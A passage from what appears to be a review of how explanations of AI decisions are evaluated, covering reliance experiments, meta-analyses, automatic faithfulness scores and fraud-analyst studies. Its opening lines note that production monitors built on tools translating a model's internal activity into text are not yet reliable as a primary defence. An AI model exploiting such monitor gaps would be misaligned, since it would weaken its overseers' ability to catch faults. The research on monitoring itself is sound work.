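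Natural language autoencoders also require a lot of computation, since they write hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation they describe. Anthropic considers it impractical to run them on every position in a long transcript, and advises users to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

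## Decision tests: do explanations improve what people decide?

A decision test measures whether explanations improve the decisions people make with an AI's advice. Participants answer questions whose answers the testers know, such as whether a hotel review is fake or what is wrong with a patient. The testers then compare how often participants are right with and without explanations.

### The experiment

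A complete experiment measures accuracy in four conditions:

- a person decides alone
- the AI decides alone
- a person decides after seeing the AI's advice
- a person decides after seeing the advice and an explanation of it

Only the last two conditions isolate the effect of the explanation, because they differ in nothing else. Comparing explained advice with a person working alone would credit the explanation with whatever the advice achieved. Testers still need the scores of the person alone and the AI alone to judge whether the two should work together at all. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than the person alone, from synergy, in which the combination also beats the AI. If *H*, *A* and *C* are the accuracy of the human, the AI and the combination, then

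$$\text{augmentation: } C>H,\qquad \text{synergy: } C>\max(H,A).$$

Suppose people judge 100 yes-or-no cases and get 60 right on their own, while the AI gets 80 right. Because each case has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong AI answers followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
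| Correct decisions (of 100) | 60 + 12 = 72 | 72 + 6 = 78 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers followed) | 40% | 70% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 25% | 10% |

The explanations raise accuracy by 6 points, but they also make people much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. In both conditions, people do better with the AI than alone (augmentation), but they don't beat the 80 they would have scored by accepting every answer, so there is no synergy.

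Whether such explanations raise accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the AI's accuracy, *u* the fall in underreliance and *o* the rise in overreliance, then

$$\text{change in accuracy}=p\,u-(1-p)\,o.$$

Here that is 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If the AI were right in only 60% of cases and people behaved in the same way, accuracy would fall by 3 percentage points. It would stay the same if the AI were right in two-thirds of cases. Testers often set the AI's accuracy by choosing which cases to include, so a result that gives only overall accuracy may reflect that choice as much as the explanations.

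*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports an experiment in which all the advice was correct, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have improved their accuracy. The result doesn't show how explanations affect decisions when the advice is wrong.

### Measuring reliance

The usual measure of overreliance counts some mistakes that people would have made without the AI. To separate these from mistakes caused by its advice, testers can ask participants for an answer, show them the advice, and let them change their answer. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this two-step procedure.

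It allows two further measures, which Schemmer and others introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their right answer when the AI was wrong.

Suppose the 60 cases that people get right on their own include 46 of the 80 the AI gets right and 14 of the 20 it gets wrong, and that nobody changes an answer the AI agrees with.

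| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (of 34 cases) | 14 (41%) | 26 (76%) |
| Relative self-reliance (of 14 cases) | 12 (86%) | 6 (43%) |

In six cases, people and the AI make the same mistake independently. Without explanations, the advice therefore causes only two of the eight errors that the first table counts as overreliance. With explanations, it causes eight of the 14.

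The two-step procedure may underestimate overreliance in practice. People who have to commit to an answer before seeing the advice may think harder than they would at work, where the advice is often on the screen from the start.

Questionnaires about trust can't replace either kind of measure. As Raees and Papangelis point out, people may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. Most of the evidence also comes from people with no stake in the task. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited novices. Experiments with professionals, such as the study of fraud analysts in the next part, are less common.

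### Experiments from 2021 to 2024

Early experiments seemed to show that explanations improve decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noticed that in every such study they listed, the AI alone would have done better than the person and AI together. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1%, the AI 87.0% and the two together 74.6%. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise people's accuracy just by persuading them to agree with the AI.

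Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy above 90% on the reviews, a level they could not reach by copying the AI.

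Everyone who received the AI's advice also saw how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, such as the words that LIME ranked highest or a justification by a human expert. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with advice and confidence, and 88% when they also saw LIME's explanation of the AI's answer. On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than either people alone or the AI alone. Explanations, even those by experts, brought no significant improvement over showing the AI's confidence.

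On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy when the answer was right and lowered it when the answer was wrong, which the averages did not show. On book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on book reviews, so participants may have learned to rely on it less.

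They also tried an adaptive explanation, which gave reasons for the AI's answer when its confidence was high and reasons for both that answer and the alternative when it was low. Participants agreed with the AI less often on the low-confidence cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI could help only if participants then found the right answer themselves.

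In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) tested 1,200 people on a harder visual task, telling apart three similar species of wild bee. Each person classified ten photographs alone, ten with AI advice, and then ten more alone to test whether the explanations had taught them anything.

Advice improved accuracy, but groups that saw explanations did no better than those that saw only the AI's answer. Nobody seemed to have learned much either, since accuracy on the last ten photographs was about the same as on the first ten. The explanations did differ in how often people accepted wrong advice:

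| What participants saw | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|
| AI's answer | 47% |
| Answer and confidence | 52% |
| Answer, confidence and concepts (CoProNN) | 48% |
| Answer, confidence and concepts (TCAV) | 45% |
| Answer, confidence and similar photographs (Gradient Similarity) | 63% |
| Answer, confidence and similar photographs (Representer Points) | 69% |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that people copy wrong predictions more often when they see explanations. Their figures support this for explanations that show similar photographs, but not for those that use concepts. Three photographs of bees with the same label may look like confirmation to someone who can't tell the species apart.

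Experts can also fail to notice a faulty model. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which clinicians at hospitals in 13 US states read patient cases with predictions from either a standard model or a systematically biased one. The clinicians were randomly assigned to see the predictions with or without explanations. Diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased model's predictions, and adding explanations did not reduce the harm.

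The rise of 4.4 points does not show the effect of the explanations alone, because the baseline had no AI advice. The result for the biased model is more informative, since clinicians did not recover from its bad advice even though the explanations showed evidence of the fault. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations clearly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

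*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports an experiment that measured the effect of an AI's prediction separately from the effect of its explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The 0.8-point gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

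### Two experiments from 2026

Newer explanations are often written in fluent prose, which might be more helpful than a heatmap. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested both on visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. The 27 participants, all master's students, answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer, then either a heatmap or an explanation by a language model. They could change their answer at each stage.

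| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The advice improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. Adding the explanation produced a small but statistically significant rise in confidence and no further gain in accuracy. No group looked at the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so the third look itself may account for some of the rise. Participants also remained far below the 76% accuracy that the researchers had told them to expect from the AI, partly because they stuck to answers they felt sure of. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if their initial confidence was lowest but only 36% if it was highest.

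Cohen and colleagues then gave 100 students in five groups similar puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on 60% of them. Students without AI scored 24.6%, while the four groups with AI advice scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding explanations, heatmaps and a list of the AI's probabilities for each option to the advice made no significant difference. But with only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

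In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked whether the tone of an explanation matters. They recruited 320 people online to predict either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw an explanation it had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

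None of the three explanation styles had a significant effect on accuracy, although Marusich and colleagues had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. People followed the AI significantly more often when they saw neutral explanations than when they saw only the prediction. Persuasive explanations had a similar but weaker effect, and the extreme style seemed to have less, perhaps because people found it unconvincing. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the AI was wrong.

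More reliance can leave accuracy nearly unchanged. GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time, so if people followed both its right and wrong answers 5 percentage points more often, accuracy would rise by only 2 points under the formula above (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). A gain this small would be very hard to detect in an experiment of this size. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI, so it doesn't show whether the advice itself helped.

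### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis pools many experiments by expressing each result on a common scale. Vaccaro and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. They published one meta-analysis in 2024 and another, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in October 2026. In *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents find the studies and extract the figures. The two meta-analyses have almost no studies in common.

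| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effects from 106 experiments | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 effects) |
| When the AI explained its advice | No significant difference in augmentation or synergy | Larger augmentation (*p* = 0.002) |

Both analyses found that people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever is better. The synergy figures average over very different situations. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was 0.46 when people were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others. It used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%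 and people with the AI scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to ignore advice.

Both analyses compare effects from conditions that had explanations with effects from conditions that did not, rather than comparing the same advice with and without an explanation. These conditions may also differ in task, participants and AI, so the new result on explanations may not overturn the old one, as it seems to. For example, the 2026 analysis found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did. If testers gave crowdworkers explanations less often, explanations would look more helpful than they are.

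Vaccaro and colleagues treat the 2026 result as exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and they say the analysis does not establish causes. The result also concerns augmentation, which compares people using AI with people working alone and so includes the benefit of the advice. It is not evidence that explanations help people and AI together to beat the AI alone. The 2024 finding has similar weaknesses as evidence that explanations make no difference, and it groups all kinds of explanation together.

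According to Marusich and colleagues, a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and others found that adding explanations based on features or rules to an AI's prediction often does not improve decisions further. The finding agrees with the individual experiments above, but the meta-analysis predates most research on explanations by language models.

### When explanations help

There is at least one clear exception. Cohen and colleagues also gave LSAT logic questions to 80 students in four groups. The AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six of the ten questions.

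| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations improved both kinds of reliance, and students who read them scored higher than the AI's 60%. This may be synergy, but no group answered the questions without advice, so the experiment cannot confirm it. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because each group had 20 students and there were only ten questions. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

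Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit questions about written arguments because students can compare the two directly. In the visual puzzles, students had to translate words into shapes. But the model, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities also differed between the two tasks, so the experiments do not show which difference mattered.

The suggestion fits an argument by Vasconcelos and others about the effort of checking an AI's advice. As Raees and Papangelis describe this research, people weigh that effort against what they would gain by getting the answer right. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases and each error costs the user £10. A check that catches every error is then worth up to £2. If checking takes £3 of effort, accepting the advice unchecked is reasonable. An explanation that reduces the effort to £1 makes checking worthwhile, so it should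 reduce overreliance. An explanation that is as hard to check as the original case won't have this effect, though it may still make the advice look more convincing.

The same reasoning implies that people will check more when mistakes have worse consequences. In an example from Raees and Papangelis, people are less likely to overrely on AI when they risk sending their boss an unprofessional email than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet. Many experiments with crowdworkers use low-stakes tasks like judging tweets, so they may exaggerate how much people overrely on AI in serious work.

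The bee experiment fits this account, because novices had no easy way to check whether the photographs supported the AI's answer. The results from clinicians shown the biased model are harder to explain. A doctor presumably knows that low bone density is not a reason to diagnose a lung disease, so checking should have been easy. Perhaps the clinicians did not understand what the highlighted areas meant, or did not look closely. Either way, an explanation that contains evidence of a mistake helps only if users recognise that evidence.

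Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice, rather than making the advice easier to check. For example, a system can ask for people's own answer before showing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the methods that improved reliance, but report no effect from explanations based on examples or features, or from displays of the AI's uncertainty. Each finding is based on at most three studies. Testers also need to check that cognitive forcing doesn't just make people reject more advice, including good advice. Inaccurate explanations can also lead careful readers to reject right answers.

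An explanation can also help by giving people information they lack. If a loan officer has not seen an applicant's payment record, an explanation that mentions a missed payment supplies a relevant fact as well as an account of the model. Researchers disagree about whether this is a separate benefit. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that explanations help with decisions only if they let people verify the AI's advice. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reply that information can be useful even if it verifies nothing. For instance, a summary of the model's accuracy doesn't reveal whether a particular answer is right, but it may help people make better use of what they already know. That seems correct in principle, though the experiments above give few examples of such information improving decisions.

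### How much an explanation could help

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be bad, people may have used it badly, or their decisions may already have been as good as they could be. Guo and colleagues developed a benchmark to distinguish these possibilities. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each outcome is for each kind of case and always makes the best choice given the information available.

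Let *u*(*a*, *s*) be the value of decision *a* when the truth is *s*. Guo and colleagues begin with two scores:

$$R_{\varnothing}=\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)],\qquad R_X=\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid x]\Bigr].$$

$R_{\varnothing}$ is the ideal decision-maker's score without seeing the case, and $R_X$ is the score after seeing all the information *x* in it. A third score, $R_H$, belongs to an ideal decision-maker who sees only what people decided without the explanation. These give three values:

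- **Theoretical value**, $R_X-R_{\varnothing}$: the most that anyone could gain from the information in the case.
- **Complementary value**, $R_X-R_H$: the part of that gain that people's decisions do not already capture.
- **Behavioural value**: the average score of real people with the explanation, minus their average score without it.

In the example of 100 cases, suppose half the right answers are "yes", so an ideal decision-maker who sees nothing gets 50 right. Suppose also that the case files contain enough information to get 90 right, so the theoretical value is 40 points. People with advice but no explanation got 72 right. If they are equally accurate on "yes" and "no" cases, an ideal decision-maker who sees only their answers can do no better than copy them, so the complementary value is 90 minus 72, or 18 points. The explanations raised the score by 6 points, a third of the complementary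 value.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation cannot improve the decisions of an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the AI's output. Software computes the explanation from those two things, so the explanation adds no information about the truth. An explanation can therefore help only people who have not seen all the information or have not made full use of it. Real people fall short in both ways, so explanations can still help them, but a developer should be able to say what people are missing and how the explanation would supply it.

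Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan and the experiments on reviews by Bansal and colleagues. The behavioural values were:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | LIME heatmap | +10 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 |
| Book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 |
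| Beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 |

On fake reviews, people's decisions without explanations reflected little of the available information, so they could have improved a lot. On book and beer reviews, people's decisions already reflected almost everything in the explanations. Guo and colleagues argue that a small trial without explanations could have predicted the disappointing result before Bansal and colleagues recruited the rest of their participants.

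The random heatmap highlighted words unrelated to the model's reasoning, yet it improved accuracy nearly as much as the real one, and the margins of error overlap. Most of the improvement therefore cannot be attributed to what the heatmaps showed about the model. Any highlighting probably made the AI's answer more convincing, which helps when the AI is much better than the person. To rule this out, testers need a fifth condition in which people see advice with a meaningless explanation.

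To estimate the benchmark, testers need cases with known answers and must decide how serious each kind of mistake is. In a medical example, Guo and colleagues give one value to a biopsy that finds a disease, another to a biopsy that finds nothing, and a third to doing no biopsy. With images and long texts, almost every case is unique, so the ideal decision-maker could appear perfect by memorising them. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to prevent this, so the estimate depends partly on the grouping. People may also know things that are not in the data, as when a doctor has examined the patient. The maximum then has to include the information contained in their decisions.

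They also applied the benchmark to an audit in which a language model, standing in for a human reader, had to work out whether another model's training data had included toxic comments. The explanations listed between one and five features from a sparse autoencoder. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the reader's accuracy improved by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. In this case, making better use of the listed features would have helped much more than finding better ones. People might do better or worse than the language model did.

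## Do automatic scores predict benefit to users?

For heatmaps, counterfactuals and Shapley values, researchers have mostly found little or no link between an explanation's automatic score and how much it helps people. A strong link would let developers choose a method by its score and skip most of the expensive tests with people.

### The Feedzai audit

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) examined whether automatic scores predict benefit to users in decisions about risk. The team, from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in the baseline.

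Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets on card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw the data, a model's risk score and, except in control reviews, an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, with short sentences generated from those values. Participants decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked any explanation as clear or confusing. The study compared eight versions of the Shapley values, all estimated by the same kind of neural network and shown in the same layout, so the explanations differed only in their content.

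The odds ratios below come from the 3,735 reviews. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from seeing no explanation. For clarity, it means the average across all explanations.

| Version | What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Mean | The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform | Any value in the range, with equal chances | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
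| Marginal | Values taken together from a random case | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Joint-marginal | Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | Values from an altered case with a different output | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

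No version reliably improved accuracy or shortened the reviews, but several raised confidence. If half of the reviews without explanations had ended in strong confidence, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that share to 61%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the explanations made people follow more wrong scores.

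The automatic scores predicted poorly which explanations people found clear. Filtered conditional scored best on insertion, sparsity (how far the attribution is concentrated on a few features) and contrast between cases on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Zero scored best on deletion, and uniform was the most stable under small changes to the input. Participants rated only these three versions as more confusing than average. When the researchers analysed individual cases and adjusted for their difficulty, none of the standard scores was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

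Sparsity was negatively associated with confidence, although developers often assume that people find sparse explanations easier to use. This may be partly because the display always showed four features, so a sparser explanation was no shorter to read. The result may not apply to displays that show fewer features when fewer matter.

The audit tested the scores against clarity and confidence, not accuracy. Its accuracy estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a true rise from 80% to 85% for five of the eight versions. All the cases used tabular data, and five professionals are too few to represent fraud analysts in general. Five of the seven authors work for Feedzai, and the fraud data are private, but the team released its records of the reviews so others can check the analysis.

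### Heatmaps and counterfactuals

Earlier studies of images also found weak links. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay participants to accept or reject an image classifier's answers. Some saw a heatmap from GradCAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small part of a picture that best supports the answer. The researchers scored the heatmaps in three ways, all based on how well they matched a box a person drew around the object. For GradCAM on ImageNet photographs, the correlations between these scores and participants' accuracy were 0.15 to 0.22. For GradCAM on dog breeds, and for Extremal Perturbation on both sets of images, they were between −0.12 and 0.07.

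A heatmap can match the box and still be unfaithful, because a classifier may rely on the background, as the husky classifier relied on snow. Nguyen and colleagues also computed the correlations only for pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the results don't show whether heatmaps with better scores help people catch the classifier's mistakes. Another comparison in the study suggests that GradCAM's information about the classifier made little difference. On ImageNet, participants were right 72.6% of the time with GradCAM and 72.1% with heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object without using the classifier.

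Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a faithfulness score called deletion in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people for prediction tests with wolves and huskies, two families of leaves, and two species of fox. The table shows participants' accuracy at predicting the model after training with explanations, divided by their accuracy after training without them.

| Heatmap | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
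|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hides parts of the picture) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Heatmaps helped people with the wolf-and-husky and leaf tasks but not with the fox task. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores, and Colin and colleagues describe the overall relation between deletion scores and usefulness as weak and possibly negative. The plain gradient was one of the two least useful methods for wolves and huskies but one of the two most useful for leaves, so even a user study on one task is a poor guide to how useful a method will be on another.

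Counterfactuals have their own automatic scores, such as the number of features that change or the distance to real cases. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, computed seven of these scores for 85 counterfactuals and asked 167 people to rate qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. The correlations were generally weak and varied between the three datasets, and combining more scores did not reliably improve the predictions. But each dataset had at most 30 counterfactuals, so the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Participants also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any score could predict their ratings.

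### Simplified tasks and real decisions

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, examined whether testing how well people predict an AI's answers is a good proxy for testing real decisions. Both of their experiments used a simulated AI that judged whether a meal's fat content exceeded a given level. One type of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and explanations.

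| Result | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanations with similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Accuracy when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

The results of the prediction test did not indicate that showing people similar meals would help them catch the AI's mistakes. People's preferences did not indicate this either, since those who judged the meals preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, which helped them less in catching mistakes.

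Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanation in a prediction test but can ignore it when making a decision. A third study, in which 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, offers some support. Thinking aloud presumably made them pay more attention to the explanations, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction test. In both experiments, neither type of explanation was better for overall accuracy. Adding explanations of either type to the advice raised accuracy at judging meals from 68% to 74%, making this one of the few experiments in which explanations improved decisions.

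Tests with professionals can mislead too if the conditions differ from their usual work. In 2021 Jesus and others reported that explanations made three fraud analysts more accurate, but half of the transactions were fraudulent and the analysts could only accept or reject them. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up experiment with the same analysts. This experiment used the real fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass doubtful transactions to a senior colleague. It also measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. Each condition covered 500 transactions. The explanation methods tested included TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, which are attribution methods for models built from decision trees.

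| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 |
| Transaction and model's score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 |

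Adding a real explanation to the score made no significant difference to revenue or accuracy, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. But the analysts felt more confident. They were certain of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone.

LIME's ranking depends on which outcome is measured. It has the highest accuracy in the table but also the greatest loss of revenue, although the differences may be due to chance. With LIME, analysts wrongly rejected fewer legitimate transactions than with the score alone, but they also caught less fraud (39% against 49%), and missed fraud is the costlier mistake. At a fraud rate of 15%, approving every transaction would give an accuracy of about 85%, higher than any condition in the table.

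The experiment had only three analysts. They saw the transactions first, then the scores and finally the explanations, so their growing experience could have hidden an effect or created the appearance of one. Feedzai staff took part in both this experiment and the 2026 audit, so the two studies are not fully independent.

### Studies that found a link

Colin and colleagues found one automatic measure that tracked usefulness. It compares the areas that a heatmap highlights in the two classes and estimates how alike they would look to a person. The more alike the estimate, the less the heatmaps helped. A heatmap can show that a model looked at a fox's ears, for example, but not which feature of the ears made it choose one species over the other. The measure may help identify tasks for which heatmaps are the wrong tool. But the researchers turned to it only after two other hypotheses failed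 to explain why heatmaps didn't help with foxes, and the correlation is based on only three tasks, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

Another approach is to replace the users with software. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, trained a model to detect fraud from the same information that Amarasinghe and colleagues' analysts had seen. If the model does better with an explanation, the explanation contains information useful for the task in a form the model can use. None of the three real methods made a significant difference, which matches the result with the analysts, but a test too weak to detect any difference would have given the same result. The simulated users predicted the analysts' decisions on individual transactions no better than the original fraud score did. Martin and colleagues recommend such simulations for choosing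 which explanations to test with people, not as a replacement for those tests.

Automatic ratings of written explanations can agree closely with human ratings. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024) reports correlations from 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the type of text. But Hase and Bansal's study of students and Buçinca and colleagues' study showed that people's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its usefulness. *ConEx* (2026) introduces a heatmap method that ranks first in the paper's own comparison on both faithfulness and human-interpretability measures, but one method's results can't show whether the two kinds of measure are correlated. None of these studies links a better faithfulness score to better decisions.

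### How often researchers test with people

Few researchers follow automatic scores with tests on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the previous decade. A second search for phrases such as "human feedback" and "user interview" narrowed these to 253. The team read them, excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 had tested an explanation with people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, its members had expected 30% to 40%.

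The true share is almost certainly higher, because Suh and colleagues did not read the other 18,001 papers. Their second search covered only titles and abstracts and required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before one such as "experiment", "test" or "evaluation". The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants". For instance, the abstract of Buçinca and colleagues' paper describes two online experiments but contains none of the required phrases. The larger set probably also includes many papers that apply an existing method to a scientific problem and have no new explanation to test.

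Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search had missed nine studies in ten, the share of papers with a user study would be only 7%. For new methods, Nauta and colleagues' figure of one in five is the better estimate, because their review covered only papers that introduced a method. Suh and colleagues' count also includes weak studies. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable.

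### The case for automatic scores

Automatic scores can be useful even if they predict benefit to users only weakly, because many of them are meant to measure faithfulness, which users cannot reliably judge by looking. For heatmaps, *AttributionLab* (2023) gives confirmation bias as the reason users cannot do this.

The fraud experiment supports this defence. Analysts lost about as much revenue with random features as with real explanations, so a company that measured only the analysts' performance would have had no reason to reject the random features. It would have needed a separate check to discover that those features did not describe the model.

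Colin and colleagues add that faithfulness and ease of understanding can conflict, so a high faithfulness score can be accurate even when the explanation helps nobody. This defence applies only to scores that measure faithfulness, and common faithfulness scores often rank the same methods in opposite orders. It also does not justify developers citing a removal score as evidence that an explanation helps users.

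In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) propose that developers use mainly automatic tests for the algorithm that generates an explanation, and user studies for the way a system presents it. Developers would then test the complete system in the setting where people will use it. This would let them discard a faulty algorithm before recruiting participants, and they could later change the display without validating the algorithm again.

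The division is not entirely clean. In the Feedzai audit, the display stayed the same and only the algorithm's baseline changed, yet the odds ratios for clarity ranged from 0.57 to 1.52. Sokol and Vogt also suggest that new counterfactual algorithms may need only automatic tests, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. Liedeker and colleagues' results count against this suggestion, because the usual scores for counterfactuals poorly predicted how people rated individual examples.

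## How suppliers test explanations by hand

Before release, a supplier can have people read a sample of explanations and decide whether they are good enough. Published guidance covers parts of such a test but not the whole procedure. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes its principles of explainable AI as a roadmap for future measurement. The sequence below therefore combines steps from different sources, mostly guidance on testing AI systems in general, with the rest from research experiments.

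### From the claim to the rubric

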